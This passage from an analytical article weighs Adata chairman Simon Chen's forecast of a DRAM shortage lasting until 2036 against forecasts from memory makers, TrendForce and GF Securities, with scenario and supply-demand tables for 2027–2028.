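Most of the take-or-pay agreements Micron's customers have signed run to the end of 2030, a longer commitment than Adata's stockpile. These agreements are better evidence that well-informed buyers expect memory to stay valuable for several years, although the customers have not committed themselves for ten.

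Like its stockpile, Adata's dividend suggests, though weakly, that the company expects prices to stay high. For the first half of 2026, the board proposed to pay shareholders NT$18 of the NT$62.46 earned per share, about 29%. Keeping the rest gave Adata money to buy more chips, but a company that feared a slump might also keep its cash.

In June 2026 Adata announced that it would help build AI data centres in four countries, including Brazil and Malaysia, and that it expected the work to start paying off in the first quarter of 2027. Han (2026), in *ADATA goes global with data centers, eyes 1Q27 payoff*, reports that one purpose was to make Adata less dependent on memory cycles.

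This plan is sensible for a company whose profit once fell 98% in a quarter, though slightly odd if the company expects no slump for ten years. Chen could fairly reply that a prudent chairman prepares for being wrong, or that data centres are a good business. Even so, the plan suggests that Adata still takes the risk of another memory slump seriously.

How well the data centres would protect Adata depends on what ends the shortage. If new factories end it while AI keeps growing, Adata would lose money on its stock of chips, but its data centres would still have customers and cheaper memory. If AI companies run short of money and stop expanding, Adata would lose money on both the chips and the data centres.

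## How other DRAM forecasts compare with Chen's

Most forecasters agree with Chen that DRAM will remain in short supply in 2027, but they disagree about 2028 and later. Companies that sell memory mostly expect the shortage to continue, while several analysts expect prices to start falling in 2028.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Simon Chen, Adata | Shortage until the middle of 2036 | Sells memory modules and holds a large stock |
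| July 2026 | SK hynix's chief executive | Worst shortage in 2027, continuing beyond 2030 | Makes DRAM |
| July 2026 | Silicon Motion's chief executive | Worse in 2027, perhaps easing from the second half of 2028 | Sells controllers for storage drives |
| July 2026 | Apacer's chief executive | Severe shortage, but smaller price rises in late 2026 | Sells memory modules |
| August 2026 | Transcend | Shortage could last through 2027 | Sells memory modules |
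| 2026 | Samsung | Worse shortage in 2027 | Makes DRAM |
| November 2026 | Micron's head in Japan | Tighter market in 2027 and 2028 | Makes DRAM |
| November 2026 | Counterpoint | Prices stabilise around the middle of 2027 | Sells market research |
| November 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Very tight 2027, caution about 2028 | Trades shares and earns fees from companies |
| November 2026 | GF Securities | Prices halve in 2028 | Earns money from share trading |
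| November 2026 | TrendForce | Prices fall from early 2028, or from late 2027 if demand is weaker | Sells market research |

SK hynix's forecast is the closest to Chen's. 吕 reports that its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected the worst shortage ever in 2027 and thought it would continue beyond 2030. Kwak also said that demand would exceed SK hynix's production capacity for the next ten years. This claim is weaker than Chen's because SK hynix has only about 30% of the market, and Samsung, Micron and CXMT could supply the demand it can't meet.

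Module makers get much of their information from memory makers, so their forecasts add little to the memory makers' own. Han (2026) reports in *Transcend warns memory shortage could extend through 2027* that Transcend's suppliers told it supply could be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. If three of Samsung's customers repeat its forecast of a shortage, their agreement is not independent evidence of one.

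Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, contrasts the memory makers' forecasts with TrendForce's. Memory makers have a reason to predict a long shortage, since customers who expect one will sign contracts sooner and on worse terms. But SK hynix has also approved investment in its Y2 factory, which is unlikely to ship many chips before 2030. This is decent evidence that the company expects strong demand in the 2030s, though a factory can pay for itself over several booms and slumps.

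Goldman Sachs judged that 2027 might bring the tightest DRAM supply in fifteen years, yet it sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK hynix shares, according to a 24 November headline in 第一财经, the Chinese business daily that published *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). These views are compatible because a target price is usually an estimate of a share's value in about a year. By late 2027, investors will be thinking about profits in 2028, and Goldman was cautious about that year.

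### TrendForce's two scenarios

TrendForce's November outlook is the most detailed of these forecasts. At a presentation in Seoul on 18 November, the company still expected conventional DRAM prices to rise throughout 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists the forecast increases as 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. Together, these amount to a rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

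On 25 November TrendForce said contract prices might be flat in the second half of 2027. If its figures for the first half still held, prices would rise between 8% and 19% over the year. On 27 November it extended the outlook to 2028 and published two scenarios, because it could not yet tell how much recent events would reduce demand. The Japanese technology site すまほん!! describes both announcements in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

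| | Base case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Server shipments | Growth slows in 2028 | Growth slows as early as 2027 |
| Buyers' behaviour | Purchasing loses a little momentum | Server makers cut purchases further and the supply chain runs down its stocks |
| Neoclouds | Nvidia may change how it helps finance them | They cut investment or merge |
| American export controls | New rules may slow demand growth in Asia | The rules become stricter |
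| Contract prices in 2027 | Rises shrink, with prices perhaps flat in the second half | Prices start falling in the fourth quarter |
| Contract prices in 2028 | All DRAM products fall from the first quarter | Prices fall faster |

In the base case, the shortage can end even if demand keeps growing, only more slowly. TrendForce expects bit supply to grow strongly from 2026 to 2028 because memory makers are adding factory capacity and moving to denser processes. It also expects growth in server shipments to slow in 2028, which would let supply catch up. PC and phone makers are unlikely to prevent this by buying more, because they have little room left to absorb higher prices.

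TrendForce reported that companies in the supply chain had been reviewing their production and sales plans for 2027 and 2028 since early in the fourth quarter. They had three worries:

- The results of the American midterm elections might affect how quickly companies can build data centres.
- Nvidia might change its financial support for neoclouds, and less support would mean fewer servers.
- The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had introduced a rule limiting the supply of advanced AI chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Chip manufacturers also need its permission to export or transfer restricted chips made for Chinese designers.

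The export rules may reduce total DRAM demand less than they reduce Chinese demand. As long as AI processors are scarce, those that can't go to data centres serving Chinese customers can go to other data centres, which will need memory for them. Similarly, other buyers took the DRAM that Chinese cloud providers gave up in the autumn. A loss of finance for neoclouds could reduce demand more, because when an American neocloud can't borrow, its budget doesn't pass to another buyer.

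The pessimistic case also depends on what buyers do with their stocks. GeekRadar points out that for this case to happen, server makers would have to do more than trim their forecasts. A company that holds 12 weeks of DRAM and decides that 8 is enough can skip 4 weeks of purchases, which would cut its orders for that quarter by about 31% even if it uses as much memory as before. If many companies did this at once, prices could fall while the number of servers was still growing. The fall would be temporary, since a company can run down its stock only once.

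TrendForce found that spot buyers of consumer DRAM, the memory in products such as televisions and routers, already preferred using up their stocks to buying more. Nanya and Winbond were also supplying more consumer DRAM as the largest makers moved production to server memory. But it is a small part of the market, and TrendForce still expects total DRAM demand to grow strongly in 2027.

### The lowered revenue estimate

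TrendForce also lowered its estimate of DRAM revenue in 2027 to $1.153 trillion, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). That would still be 69% more than in 2026, which seems hard to reconcile with prices that barely rise.

Part of the explanation is that prices rose so much during 2026. At the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly figures, the price of conventional DRAM at the end of 2026 is about 27% above the average for the year. If it stayed at that level throughout 2027, the average price that year would be 27% higher than in 2026. If it rose 7.5% in the first quarter and 5.5% in the second, then stayed flat, the average would be about 43% higher. Shipments would then have to grow by only 18% to produce 69% more revenue.

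This calculation treats all DRAM as conventional. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, and a price near the top of that range would raise revenue further. On these rough figures, the price rises of 2026 account for about 27 of the 69 percentage points of revenue growth. The rest comes from larger shipments and further price rises in the first half of 2027. Revenue could therefore grow this much without the shortage getting worse.

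### How far prices might fall

TrendForce forecast that prices would fall in 2028 but didn't say by how much. Jeff Pu, an analyst at the Chinese brokerage GF Securities, had expected quarterly price rises of 10%, 7%, 5% and 3% in 2027, but cut these to 6%, 3%, 0% and 0%, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期，2028年基准情景常规DRAM价格或较2027年跌50%* (2026). This lowers the expected rise over the year from 27% to 9%.

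Pu then gave three possible prices for conventional DRAM in 2028, compared with $16 per gigabyte in 2027. The last column shows an estimate of how far each would be from the price before the steepest part of the boom, assuming Pu's prices move in line with TrendForce's.

| Scenario | Price per gigabyte in 2028 | Change from 2027 | Multiple of the price in the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
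| Strong demand | $12 | −25% | 4.5–5.4 |
| Base case | $8 | −50% | 3.0–3.6 |
| Weak demand | $4 | −75% | 1.5–1.8 |

Pu's $16 is well below the roughly $26 per gigabyte that large buyers paid for DDR5 chips in October 2026, so Pu is probably averaging a different mix of products or contracts. The percentages are more useful than the dollar amounts.

Prices fall in all three scenarios, even the one with strong demand, but stay above their 2025 level. TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* sensibly tells readers to temper their expectations. The 75% fall is GF Securities' worst case, but the article calls it the extreme best case, which it would be for someone buying a computer.

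Prices could halve without a huge glut. With the price elasticity of −0.1 from the earlier illustration, prices would halve if supply grew about 7% more than demand would have grown at unchanged prices. The excess needed is probably larger over a whole year, because buyers respond more over a year than over a quarter. With an elasticity of −0.2, it would be about 15%.

Pu's forecast is also not fully independent of TrendForce's, because he lowered his price forecasts for 2027 after TrendForce found that DRAM demand was weaker than expected. His agreement with TrendForce is therefore only slightly better evidence than TrendForce's forecast alone, just as Transcend's warning adds little to what its suppliers believe.

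### Evidence that DRAM will stay short in 2027

Memory makers have already sold much of their 2027 output. By September 2026, Micron had sold 75% of its 2027 capacity, and SK hynix's signed and planned contracts covered almost all its DRAM until 2029. PC makers were competing for chips from CXMT, which was fully booked until the end of 2027, according to a July headline on 3DMGame. In November, EconoTimes relayed a South Korean report that Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year supply agreement starting in 2027.

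A Bank of America supply-chain survey published in September found that large cloud providers had already signed DRAM contracts for the first quarter of 2027 at higher prices than for the fourth quarter of 2026. The survey also put the third-quarter price rise at 20% to 30%. That matches Adata's forecast and is well above TrendForce's estimate of 13% to 18%, so Chen may have been right about that quarter.

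Advance sales show that memory makers will have customers in 2027, but a company can sell everything it makes without leaving any buyer short. Reports of reduced deliveries are more direct evidence of a shortage. In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two or three quarters. In July, the module maker Apacer had warned of a larger possible cut, according to the headline of Han's *Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%* (2026).

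The sources of these figures were most likely describing the supply left for module makers and other smaller customers after the memory makers have served cloud providers. That would be a severe shortage for Apacer, even in a year of record world DRAM output. The figures cannot describe total world output, because memory makers are adding capacity and TrendForce expects bit supply to grow. If total supply fell by 30% and the elasticity were −0.1, prices would rise about 35-fold, whereas TrendForce forecast a rise of 10% to 15% for the fourth quarter.

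Chen's own statements after July were mostly about 2027. When Adata published its second-quarter results on 28 July, it expected memory buyers to have little room to negotiate in 2027, according to the headline of DIGITIMES's *威剛2Q首度獲利突破百億元 記憶體買方2027恐無議價空間* (2026). In August, Adata said DRAM supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, Han reports. On 29 October, as Adata announced another record profit, Chen warned that the DRAM shortage was getting worse, according to 吳's *威剛前3季賺贏過去25年！EPS衝101.47元 陳立白示警DRAM缺貨加劇* (2026). In December, he forecast a DRAM shortage throughout 2027, DIGITIMES reported.

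The forecast about bargaining looks doubtful, because by early December some buyers were resisting price increases or postponing purchases. Buyers who can wait have some bargaining power, even if they eventually have to buy.

Chen's December forecast is much safer, and TrendForce agrees with it. A tight market in 2027 would support Chen and TrendForce equally, because their forecasts don't conflict until 2028.

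### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different periods. Transcend said that the shortage could last through 2027, which does not rule out a longer one. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise in the middle of 2027, after which they could fall or rise again. TrendForce's forecast for 2028 and SK hynix's forecast of a shortage beyond 2030 could both be right if demand picks up again in between. If Chen means that there will be a shortage in every year, his forecast does not allow for a break in the shortage.

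Memory makers and module makers usually forecast supply, while TrendForce and GF Securities forecast prices. Prices can level off during a shortage but are unlikely to keep falling, so TrendForce's prediction of flat prices in the second half of 2027 is compatible with Chen's forecast, but its prediction of falling prices in 2028 is not.

The most important difference between forecasters is how fast they expect server demand to grow. They can see roughly the same factories under construction, so their estimates of supply in 2028 should be similar, but a modest difference in expected demand is enough to change a forecast from a shortage to a surplus.

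Suppose that demand is 2% above supply in 2026, close to TrendForce's July estimate, and grows 25% in 2027. Wang and colleagues' factory figures imply that bit supply will grow about 21% in 2027 and 25% in 2028, before subtracting the bits lost to HBM. The balance in 2028 then depends on that year's demand growth at constant prices:

| Growth in demand in 2028 | Supply compared with demand |
|---|---|
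| 30% | 9% too low |
| 25% | 5% too low |
| 20% | 1% too low |
| 15% | 3% too high |
| 10% | 8% too high |

The market balances when demand grows by about 19%. If servers use half of all DRAM and other demand stays flat, total demand grows 25% when server demand grows 50%, and 15% when server demand grows 30%. Even 30% would be very fast for almost any industry, so an analyst can be quite optimistic about AI and still expect a DRAM surplus in 2028.

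Chen complains that analysts underestimate AI, and TrendForce has underestimated server growth before. If it has done so again by even five or ten percentage points, the fall it predicts for 2028 may not happen that year.

### How much TrendForce has revised its forecasts

In 2025 TrendForce predicted that DRAM prices would fall in early 2026. It changed its view of the first half of 2026 almost completely within two weeks in September 2025.

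| Date | TrendForce's forecast for the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Falling contract prices are more likely |
| 3 September 2025 | Prices will peak in late 2025 and fall from early 2026 |
| 10 September 2025 | Prices will fall by less than previously expected |
| 17 September 2025 | A slight shortage will support prices |

Conventional DRAM prices then rose by 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026. The company had changed the direction of its forecast in time but did not foresee how large the rise would be.

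TrendForce's reasons for expecting a fall were similar to the ones it gave in November 2026. In July 2025, it thought that tariffs would discourage consumers from replacing their devices, that businesses would become cautious about investment, and that buyers had built up large stocks. In early September, it added that denser manufacturing processes would increase supply. A week later, it was raising its server forecast because of AI. Even after it stopped expecting a fall in the first half of 2026, it advised caution about the second half because government policy was uncertain.

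TrendForce has revised its revenue forecasts just as heavily. In May 2026, it raised its forecast of worldwide memory sales in 2027 from $842.7 billion to more than $1.28 trillion. Its lowered November estimates for DRAM and NAND still add up to $1.57 trillion, about 23% more than the May forecast, so TrendForce must have raised its figures considerably after May before cutting them in November.

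The price outlook has also changed quickly. In March, TrendForce said significant new output was still a long way off. On 30 July, it expected supply to tighten in 2027 and prices to keep rising. Less than four months later, it thought prices might be flat by the second half of 2027.

TrendForce is right to change its forecasts when buyers change their orders. But its view of the next two quarters can reverse within two weeks, so it cannot know in which quarter of 2028 prices will start to fall. Its largest recent DRAM errors were underestimates, so Chen has some reason to expect another underestimate.

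The case for a fall in DRAM prices is stronger now than it was in 2025. TrendForce expected more supply then from denser processes. Memory makers are now also building large new factories, some of which should open in 2027. Prices are also far higher, so buyers have much more reason to economise. These are good reasons to expect a fall at some point, but we can't use them to predict when.

The exact date when prices start to fall matters more for planning a computer purchase than for judging Chen's forecast. Even if they start to fall in early 2030, two years later than TrendForce forecasts, more than six of Chen's ten years will remain.
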